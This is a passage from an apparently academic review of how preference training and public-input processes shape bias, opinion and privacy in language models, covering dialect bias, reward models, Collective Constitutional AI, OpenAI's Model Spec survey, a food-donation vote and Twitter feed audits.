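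*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) has since repeated the dialect test on newer models. It used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning and asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. It reports differences as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models saw one tweet at a time, standard English scored higher for being articulate by 0.59 to 0.69, while the difference for determination was below 0.2.

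Showing both tweets together made most of the differences larger. The differences for DeepSeek-V3 grew by 52% on average, though some other versions of Llama showed weaker effects. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants is also asking it to compare them, so tests that show one text at a time may understate the harm.

Hofmann and colleagues had found that model outputs were more favourable when race was explicit, but Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the side-by-side ratings worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar result. In its word-association test, 44 of 60 comparisons showed a significant difference between naming a dialect and using it, and in 70% of those the bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect. These findings are compatible with Hofmann's if post-training teaches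 models to describe African Americans favourably as a group but not to judge a labelled piece of dialect fairly. However, none of the newer dialect tests included the same model without post-training, so they show that the prejudice persists, but not whether feedback increased it.

### What reward models prefer

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for prejudice against African American English. They used software to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, into African American English, and checked how often each model gave the better response the higher score. Accuracy fell after translation for every model, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

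All 17 reward models also scored standard English higher than the translations into African American English, with *d* between 0.44 and 1.03. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The models may have been penalising awkward translation as well as dialect, since people who checked part of the translation method rated its output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written texts were also an imperfect test, because most were tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

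When a question was written in African American English, the reward models also favoured replies in standard English. Whether this harms users depends on what they want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The lower accuracy could come from the raters' comparisons, which contain little African American English, or from pretraining. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Translating the test questions shows that a reward model handles the dialect worse, but it can't show which of these causes is responsible.

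Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions reward models favour. Elle had seven models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 social groups. The overall match with people's opinions depended mostly on the model. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was much more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models (1 would mean an identical order). The best-matched groups included Southerners and people with less formal education, so the models did not simply reflect a university-educated elite.

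These rankings may be misleading because Elle converted each model's scores into percentages. A model that gives every answer nearly the same score will appear to have evenly spread opinions, so it will seem closest to the groups whose members disagree most. The same study found that some reward models prefer stereotyped answers, for example about which of two men planted a bomb, and that asking a model to take a particular group's view did not overcome its biases.

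### Which countries and opinions training favours

A language model does not always adopt the biases of the reward model used to train it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested one reward model, Starling, on 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of 19 countries closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll. The language model trained with Starling did not adopt this ranking and stayed close to its starting model, probably because the training included few such questions.

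Ryan and colleagues also tested models at successive stages of post-training. In one test, a model read a conversation between two people playing a word game and guessed the secret word. Accuracy for American, Indian and Nigerian English differed by about one percentage point before post-training and by as much as 17.1 points afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the increase. In one model, it raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference training changed little. Speakers of all three varieties got a better system, so whether the result counts as harm depends on whether one compares them with their earlier position or with one another. An egalitarian would object to the gap itself, while a prioritarian would ask how badly off the Indian and Nigerian speakers were left.

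The models' answers to opinion questions also moved towards those of Americans. On 245 survey questions, Llama 2's answers agreed slightly more with Nigerians' than with Americans' before post-training, by 2.5 points, and more with Americans' afterwards, by 3.5 points. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change much relative to agreement with Americans. Meta had not released the intermediate version of this model, so the test cannot show which stage of post-training caused the shift.

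Work on newer models supports the importance of fine-tuning. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training and asked the copies 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another language model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning one Llama model on a set of real chatbot conversations made it 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration. Fine-tuning on a set of artificial instructions raised neutrality by only one point and support by 15 points.

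Preference training usually moved opinions less, because the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets took almost the same positions. But it was not always harmless, since one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two responses clearly disagreed, preference training did change the models' opinions, in ways that depended on the training method. A company that collects ratings for helpfulness may therefore change its model's political opinions very little. If it asks a divided public to choose between opposing answers, it should expect the model's opinions to depend on which method it uses.

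### Disagreement about what is unsafe

Present-day safety harm is harder to test. Researchers can't let a chatbot injure people to see which training method prevents it, so they ask people to judge whether conversations are safe. For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans rate each of 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. For each of 990 other conversations, they collected 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

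Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* and found that judgements varied with combinations of ethnicity, gender and age. Ethnicity and gender interacted most strongly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to the severity of harm in a conversation. A developer who balanced the raters by gender and separately by ethnicity could still miss these combined effects.

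As an invented example, suppose that 23 of the 123 raters belong to one ethnic group, and that 16 of them call a reply unsafe, as do 20 of the other 100. About 70% of the group then consider the reply unsafe, but only 29% of all raters do. A majority vote would label it safe and hide the group's objection. Recording the 29% would preserve some of the disagreement, but the figure would be the same if 29% of every group had objected. Researchers can distinguish a reply that troubles one group from one that troubles some people in every group only if they record who gave each rating.

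*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) includes such a record for 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. The participants chose what to talk about, which makes the conversations realistic but complicates comparisons between groups. If older people give lower ratings, they may have stricter standards or may have raised harder subjects. In one part of the DICES data, all the raters judged the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups there must come from the raters.

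Neither dataset measures injury. Raters can call a harmless joke unsafe and miss dangerous medical advice that sounds sensible. Some examples from Mire and colleagues are closer to the harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI. One reward model preferred a reply that refused to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN when the replies were in standard English, but preferred the reply that gave a number when they were translated into African American English. Another favoured a cautious answer about blood test results in standard English, but an enthusiastic offer to interpret them in African American English. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate errors, so they do not show how often dialect weakens a safeguard, but they do show how unfair treatment of a dialect could also make replies less safe.

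### Whose ratings a model reveals

Records of who gave each rating also put raters' privacy at risk. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tested whether an outsider could tell if a particular comparison had been part of a model's preference training. Their attack measures how much that training changed the model's probability of producing the preferred response and the rejected one. If the two changes differ by an unusually large amount, the comparison was probably in the training data.

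The attack worked better on models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) than on models trained by standard RLHF. DPO adjusts the language model directly on each pair of responses, without a reward model. To identify a rater, an attacker who has identified a comparison would also need to connect its text to a person. This is easier if people wrote their own prompts, as the PRISM participants did.

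The usual defence is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result. If a parameter *ε* sets the limit, adding or changing that data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^*ε*. A simple way to protect a rater's choice is to record it correctly with probability *e*^*ε*/(1 + *e*^*ε*) and reverse it otherwise. With *ε* at 1, about 73% of choices stay as they were. If 60% of raters really prefer *y* to *z*, only about 55% of the recorded choices will favour *y*:

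0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27 ≈ 0.55

A developer who knows how often the choices were reversed can correct for it, but needs nearly five times as many comparisons to estimate the true percentage as accurately as with unaltered data. If a group supplied 500 comparisons, the protected versions are about as informative as 100 ordinary ones. The larger group loses the same proportion of its information but still has plenty left. The method also hides only the choice, so any personal details in the text remain exposed.

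Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) protected the text too. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, they trained versions of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and to summarise posts, and reported that the private models remained competitive with ordinary ones. They measured average quality on easy tasks with old, small models. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that private training can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others. A privately trained program for guessing gender from photographs lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. If preference training behaves similarly, protecting raters' privacy could worsen discrimination against the smallest groups among them.

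### Training rules meant to protect minorities

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns the rule that favours the worst-off group into a training method. It estimates a separate reward model for each group of raters, then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group scores lowest. The method infers the groups from patterns in how raters compare responses, so raters do not have to state their race or income. In tests on GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised win rates in these comparisons by more than 16% on average over ordinary RLHF and by more than 33% for minority groups, with no loss for the majority.

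Preference training can help one group without leaving another worse off only if the groups' wishes are compatible. The researchers created groups that wanted different qualities, such as a positive tone or a short answer, and a response can have both. When two groups want opposite things, helping one makes the other worse off. Suppose 90% of users want a chatbot to tell a certain joke, 10% want it not to, and each side gains 1 when it gets its way. Always telling the joke gives an average of 0.9. Under the rule that maximises the worst-off group's result, the chatbot tells it half the time, which raises the minority from 0 to 0.5, lowers the majority from 1 to 0.5, and reduces the average to 0.5. The published gains are therefore weak evidence about the conflicts that worry researchers who study discrimination.

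*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses no reward model and gives more weight during training to whichever group the model serves worst. On survey answers from several countries, it improved results for the worst-served group and narrowed the differences between groups. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method requires a group label for each comparison. It could also give heavy weight to a group whose answers are hard to predict for other reasons, such as careless rating.

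These two methods protect groups of raters, but people who speak a stigmatised dialect may not be among the raters. Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct the prejudice itself by training Llama 3.1 to give a tweet in African American English the same scores it had given the version in standard English. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the score differences shrank for about half of the twelve traits and grew for several others, including intelligence. When it rated them side by side, the differences grew for eight of the twelve. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better but gave less consistent results.

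Sun and colleagues also took the internal activity that "black" and "white" produce in a prompt plainly about race, and inserted it into a smaller Llama model as it answered the implicit prompts. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, still far above the 50% that random pairing would give. Adding this representation of race reduced the model's bias, which counts against the common remedy of removing every trace of race from a system.

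### Separating the rule from the raters and from pretraining

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and from Gemma, a Google model, with the same data and settings, so neither the raters nor the aggregation rule can explain differences between them. When a prompt asked for "the greatest thing ever" in one word, the reward models based on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, and those based on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. Llama and Gemma already differed in this way after pretraining.

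More comparisons reduced the difference, but removing most of it in the main experiment took roughly 100,000. With Qwen as a third starting point, that many comparisons were not enough. Christian and colleagues studied leanings toward love and freedom, which are not harms, and did not test for prejudice. But if preference data do not easily override such a mild leaning, replacing unrepresentative raters may do little about stereotypes that a model learned from billions of web pages.

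An experimenter can isolate the effect of who the raters are by changing the mix of opinions and keeping everything else the same. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. They built eleven training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained three pretrained models on each set in five ways. One used only supervised fine-tuning, and the others followed it with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both in either order.

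On questions the training had covered, every method exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions. A company could therefore recruit raters in proportion to the population and still get a model that underrepresents the minority's views. The effect was weakest in the two sequences that ended with GRPO, and mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but less strongly.

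Supervised fine-tuning alone, which uses no comparisons or reward model, also exaggerated the imbalance. The majority's extra advantage in this experiment is therefore not specific to the Borda rule or to preference training. It may arise whenever a model learns to settle on one answer to a question people disagree on.

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a model's existing political leaning. A second round of fine-tuning on evenly balanced answers brought the model back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. DPO on the same answers left a strong leaning almost intact, and correcting it with DPO took a clear majority of opposing answers. So a representative set of raters can fail to correct an earlier bias, depending on the training method. The leanings also passed to smaller models trained on the biased model's answers to ordinary tasks that did not call for opinions.

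The table shows what each comparison can isolate.

| Experiment | What differs between the models | What stays the same | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | All of post-training | Pretraining | Post-training as a whole |
| Ryan and colleagues | Stage of post-training | Pretraining | Fine-tuning or preference training, where both versions are public |
| Christian and colleagues | Pretrained model | Comparisons and training settings | Pretraining |
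| Liu and colleagues | Mix of opinions, training method | Pretrained model and questions | Who supplied the opinions, and the method |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the voting rule. A team could do this by training the same pretrained model three times on the same comparisons, with each rater's group known. It would train the model once in the standard way, once after reducing each comparison to the majority's choice (as Halpern and colleagues say many developers do), and once with a rule that protects the worst-off group. If the three models differed in how they judged speakers of African American English, the rule would be the cause. Running the test with two mixes of raters and two pretrained models would take twelve training runs, and would show whether a rule that protects a minority still works when few raters belong to that minority.

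## What happened when people's preferences were aggregated in practice

Several organisations have collected people's preferences and combined them to decide how an AI system should behave. Two of the projects below were about chatbots, and a third was about software for distributing donated food. By contrast, a social network used people's clicks and replies to decide what to show them, without asking what they wanted to see.

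### A constitution the public voted on

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The two organizations used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, an AI system compares possible responses and picks one according to an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the opaque choices of RLHF raters.

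*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a vote among 1,002 adults recruited to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

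The organisers chose among these using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that does. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own published constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

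Suppose, as an invented example, that the larger group has 65% of the participants. A statement supported by everyone in that group and 60% of the smaller group has 86% support overall, but it fails because its score is 1 × 0.60 = 0.60. A statement supported by 86% of each group has the same overall support but passes, with a score of 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74.

No statement could pass unless at least 72% of each group agreed, a stricter test than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests by calling the process a kind of majority rule. But the score protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns. If everyone supports a statement except a quarter of the smaller group, it scores 0.75 and passes, although nearly 9% of all participants object. A minority at risk of discrimination could easily be smaller than that. The organisers could not check for this by race because the survey company's tools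 did not track race, and they chose not to break down the votes by other characteristics, partly to protect participants' privacy.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They tested both on the Bias Benchmark for QA, which contains questions about people in situations described without the information needed to answer. The model with the public constitution had a lower bias score than the one with Anthropic's in all nine social categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. The public constitution included a preference for responses adapted to people with disabilities, while Anthropic's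 had no specific focus on accessibility. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the models' scores differed by less than half a percentage point.

Some of the improvement may come from the public model declining to answer more often. When a question lacks the necessary information, "I can't tell" is the unbiased reply, and a model trained to be impartial may be more likely to give it. In a separate test based on opinion surveys, the public model did decline more questions. Huang and colleagues think this is why its answers resembled those of Americans of every political leaning slightly less than the other model's did. Declining to guess is an improvement if the alternative is a stereotype, but the benchmark shows little about how the model would treat people when it has to judge them, as in the dialect experiments on hiring and criminal trials.

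The public model did no better on a second measure of harm. Raters tried to draw harmful responses out of the models and chose the less harmful response. They slightly favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 22 points on the Elo scale, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues treat the two models as equivalent on this measure.

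The organisers kept the final decision. They set the cut-off, merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions, and they don't report a participant vote on the finished text. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

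### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI began with its existing Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States.

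The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each of them saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained each ranking. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

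The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would agree half the time. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the rules. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's partly because of that training and not because of the Model Spec. An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If 5% of participants agreed only 40% of the time and everyone else agreed 82% of the time, the average would still be about 80%.

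OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and checked whether the wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher's approach was better at picking up implications. For one conversation, the researcher concluded that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a conclusion the automated method missed.

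That example concerns the kind of injury alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI. But the survey measured agreement with a set of rules, not harm, so it could not show whether changing a rule would make conversations safer.

OpenAI made the final decision through an internal review, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or practicality. Participants did not get to confirm that the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company is investing. This shows a commitment to the approach but does not establish that another round has taken place.

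### Votes on who receives donated food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave participants more direct influence over a system's recommendations. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity's staff chose a recipient for each donation and tended to pick organisations they had dealt with recently, and without anyone intending it, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

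The researchers recruited staff, donors, volunteers and people from the recipient organisations. Each participant chose between 40 and 50 times which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and other factors. The researchers trained a model on each person's choices to learn how much weight that person gave each factor. Some participants also wrote an explicit scoring rule, then decided whether the rule or the model represented them better. Ten of the 15 who made this decision picked the model.

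For each new donation, the 23 participants' models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the total. The software shows the twelve highest-scoring recipients to a human dispatcher, who makes the final decision. Nearly all participants liked this arrangement, because a dispatcher may have information that the software lacks.

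Lee and colleagues worked out who would have received 1,760 food donations from 2018 if the combined models had chosen the recipients. They compared the result with the staff's actual choices and with those of a program that picked recipients at random.

| Measure | Staff's decisions | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal shares, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
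| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The random program produced even less inequality, at 32, so the charity could have spread donations more evenly without a vote, just by no longer relying on its staff's memories. Unlike the random program, though, the combined models favoured poorer areas, because of what the participants had said mattered. One sensible person's scoring rule might have done as well as all 23 models together, but Lee and colleagues did not test one.

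All of these figures come from a simulation, whereas in practice a dispatcher could pass over the first recommendation. The simulation also counted donations to organisations, so it could not show whether anyone was less hungry. The charity's field has since adopted a similar approach. Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms* describes software that suggests recipients partly by how long they have waited since their last donation, and leaves important decisions to people. This similarity does not establish that the participants' votes influenced the software.

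### Clicks as votes

One of the charity's decision-makers gave different answers depending on how the researchers asked. When she wrote a scoring rule, she favoured recipients in areas with low incomes and high poverty. When she chose between pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She picked the model based on her choices because she considered it more practical. Another participant preferred his written rule because he thought policy should rest on principles, even though the rule predicted only 76% of his later answers and the model based on his choices predicted 90%.

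Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report. They have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more, because what people say may not predict how they behave. But behaviour can also mislead because, as Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, people's circumstances limit their choices, and someone may give up one thing they value for another. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an attempt to follow what Li calls ideal preferences, whereas a social network that ranks posts by predicted clicks follows revealed ones.

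An and Du count rankings learned from users' clicks as machine learning systems that aggregate preferences implicitly. Each user sees a different feed, so the result isn't one standard for everybody, but the company still has to decide which actions count as approval and how much each one counts. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes.

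Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two kinds of preference for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

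The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological set (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side. Users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, so the algorithm failed to give people what they said they wanted in politics. They rated its tweets as a whole slightly higher, by 0.06. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

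Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets according to the user's stated preferences. The new selection contained less anger and less partisan content. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the amount of hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People can thus state preferences that take account of their own interests but not those of others, as in the earlier example of the user who asks for a demeaning joke. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side. This tie-breaking required a judgement about harm in addition to the users' preferences. The re-ranking used only about 20 tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had already chosen, so a ranking with access to every tweet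 might give different results.

A newer audit of the same network, now called X, found a similar gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or concern for nature, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

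Replies may explain part of this. Users mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not fit theirs. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Users who reply to object to a post could therefore be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

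A moment of anger at a tweet is much less serious than psychological injury, and neither audit measured discrimination or loss of privacy. The audits are relevant to the other cases because of the method of aggregation they examined. A chatbot company that trained on how long users stay in a conversation would be aggregating preferences the way Twitter did. A company that asks people to vote on principles gets their more considered views, which may differ from the preferences inferred from their behavior.

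### Aggregation without a forecast

None of these projects depended on a belief that transformative AI is near. In 2018, the food charity was distributing donations unfairly, and its staff, donors, volunteers and recipients disagreed about how to balance need against travel time. Combining their preferences was a way to address both problems. Lee and colleagues say nothing about superintelligence, and their work would be just as useful if AI made no further progress.

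Huang and colleagues said they consulted the public because companies were deploying language models more widely, and because people disproportionately harmed by a system are well placed to recognise the harm. They presented the work at FAccT, the fairness conference, and listed both "AI alignment" and "AI ethics" as keywords. OpenAI connects its survey to its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but the survey asked about current chatbots, and nothing in it depended on AGI arriving soon.

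Some researchers have worked on both sides of the supposed divide. Alex Tamkin worked on the public constitution and led Anthropic's discrimination study. Micah Carroll worked on the Twitter audit and on the critique of Harsanyi's premises in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Ariel Procaccia helped design the food charity's vote, years before proving that reward models are sensitive to near-copies. We can't tell from a few examples how common this is, but these researchers moved between the subjects without any obvious change in their views about the future.

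### Who took part and who decided

Critics of public-input exercises say the participants are unrepresentative, the organisers keep all the power, and the resulting systems barely change. The table shows how far the first two objections apply to each case.

| Case | People left out | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Public constitution | People outside the US, and Americans unfamiliar with generative AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project |
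| OpenAI's survey | People who do not read English | OpenAI |
| Food donations | People who eat the food | A dispatcher at the charity |
| Twitter's ranking | People whom tweets affect but who do not use Twitter | Twitter, by choosing which actions to count |

A sample can match the population and still be too small to reveal what a minority thinks. In the vote on the constitution, each of the 275 statements received an average of about 139 votes. A group that made up 2% of the participants would have cast only about three of the votes on each statement. Huang and colleagues accept that their sample was small and not globally representative, and they do not claim that it expressed the will of the American public. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They suggest that communities with little experience of AI would need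 more explanation and time.

One remedy is to hold separate consultations with the people most at risk. Li cites a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States whose preferred rules for AI differed from those of developers. A general survey could easily miss such differences, just as an average safety rating can hide one group's objections. But Li adds that separate consultation makes the groups responsible for working out and communicating their values, and that those with fewer resources to organise may get worse results. In the food charity's case, recipient organisations often had no reliable way even to contact the people they fed, some of whom lacked regular access to email or a phone. Lee and colleagues planned to include these people in a later version.

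The objection about power applies most clearly to OpenAI. The company selected the prompts, wrote the candidate responses, decided which proposals to adopt, and said it was less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. It replies that the participants judged individual responses without considering wider risks. For example, a person might reasonably prefer a more permissive answer about politics without considering that someone could use the chatbot to manipulate millions of people. OpenAI also published the data, so outsiders can check which public preferences it did not follow. It concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

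OpenAI's reply has some merit. If most participants had preferred responses that demean a minority, a veto could have let the company protect that minority from a harmful binding vote. But the company can also use a veto to reject a demand for more protection because it would be expensive. Whether the veto helps people at risk depends on how the company uses it, and outsiders can judge that only if the company publishes its reasons for each proposal it rejects.

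The food charity shared more of its power because the participants' votes produced the ranking, though its staff held almost half of the votes. One volunteer thought the result was fair, but trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She would not have learned this if the process had shown participants only the final result. Taking part led eight others to view the charity more favourably. That could be a benefit in itself, or it could make people less inclined to challenge a system that still treats them badly.

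The strongest evidence that the effects were small is that raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the model trained on the public constitution and the one trained on Anthropic's. This is not surprising, because half of the concepts were the same and the training used the same prompts. Huang and colleagues respond that prompts and tests designed around the public's principles might have revealed larger differences, and they point to the public model's lower bias scores. In OpenAI's case, 80% agreement with the Model Spec left limited room for change. That agreement could mean that the Spec already suited most people, or that the four responses on offer did not include what dissatisfied participants wanted.

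### What the comparisons leave open

The two models in the public constitution experiment differed only in their principles, so the experiment gives good evidence that the constitution caused the difference in bias scores. But it does not show that public participation caused it. A constitution written by Anthropic's staff that stressed impartiality and disability might have reduced bias just as much. To test whether participation mattered, the organisers would have needed a third model, trained on principles that experts had chosen specifically to reduce bias. To test the voting rule, they would have needed a fourth, trained on the statements with the most overall support, regardless of their support within each opinion group.

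OpenAI's survey had no comparison of this kind. If complaints about its chatbots fell after it revised the Model Spec, the cause could be the public's suggestions, a newer model, or safety measures introduced at the same time. OpenAI says it generated some of the survey's responses before one such change to its safety training, so they did not represent its latest models even at the time.

The Twitter audit compared two sets of tweets for each person, which rules out differences between people as an explanation. But it captured a single moment. Over months, an algorithm also affects which accounts people follow and what they write, so it influences the chronological set too. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

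Successful projects are also more likely to be published. A charity that asks for help distributing food more fairly is probably more willing than most organisations to act on the answer, and researchers whose participants could not agree may have had less to report. Lee and colleagues say they don't know how their method would work where opinions are polarised. The vote on the constitution doesn't show this either, because its participants mostly agreed. For a typical statement, the gap between the shares of votes for and against was about 75 percentage points.

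## Theories that treat both problems as one

A company whose chatbot serves people with different values has to decide how one system should treat many people, and so does a company whose hiring software rejects too many applicants from one group. Three theories published between 2022 and 2024 treat these as the same decision.

### Harm to other people as a failure of alignment

Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment, meaning agreement with the operator's goals, into three tasks. The operator has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and get the system to act on it. Social alignment involves the same tasks, but the first is much harder because the goal must take account of everyone the system affects.

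Korinek and Balwit explain the difference using externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. A system that spies on people, tricks consumers into buying things, unfairly rejects job applicants or puts people out of work harms people who had no say in its use. Externalities can also be good, as when a scientific research tool brings benefits that its maker never collects. Social alignment doesn't require operators to eliminate every harm to others. Korinek and Balwit would accept a system that displaces some jobs if it created enough value, but they think many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to justify.

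This definition covers both Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and a biased résumé filter. Both systems should have goals that take account of everyone they affect, which means all of humanity for Yudkowsky's machine and the employer and applicants for the filter. A filter that marks down one racial group fails this test, as would a superintelligence that ignored half of humanity. Korinek and Balwit read Yudkowsky's phrase "our wish" as a description of social alignment.

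The filter can also fail on direct alignment. In their résumé example, the developer removes race from the data, but the program infers it from names and addresses. If he had not cared about bias, the failure would be only social. They also call a social network that polarises its users a direct failure if the developer is dismayed by the result, and a social failure if he finds out and carries on. The harm is the same either way, and an audit would give the same figures. The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy, since a dismayed developer needs better tools, while an indifferent one has to be constrained by a law or a tax.

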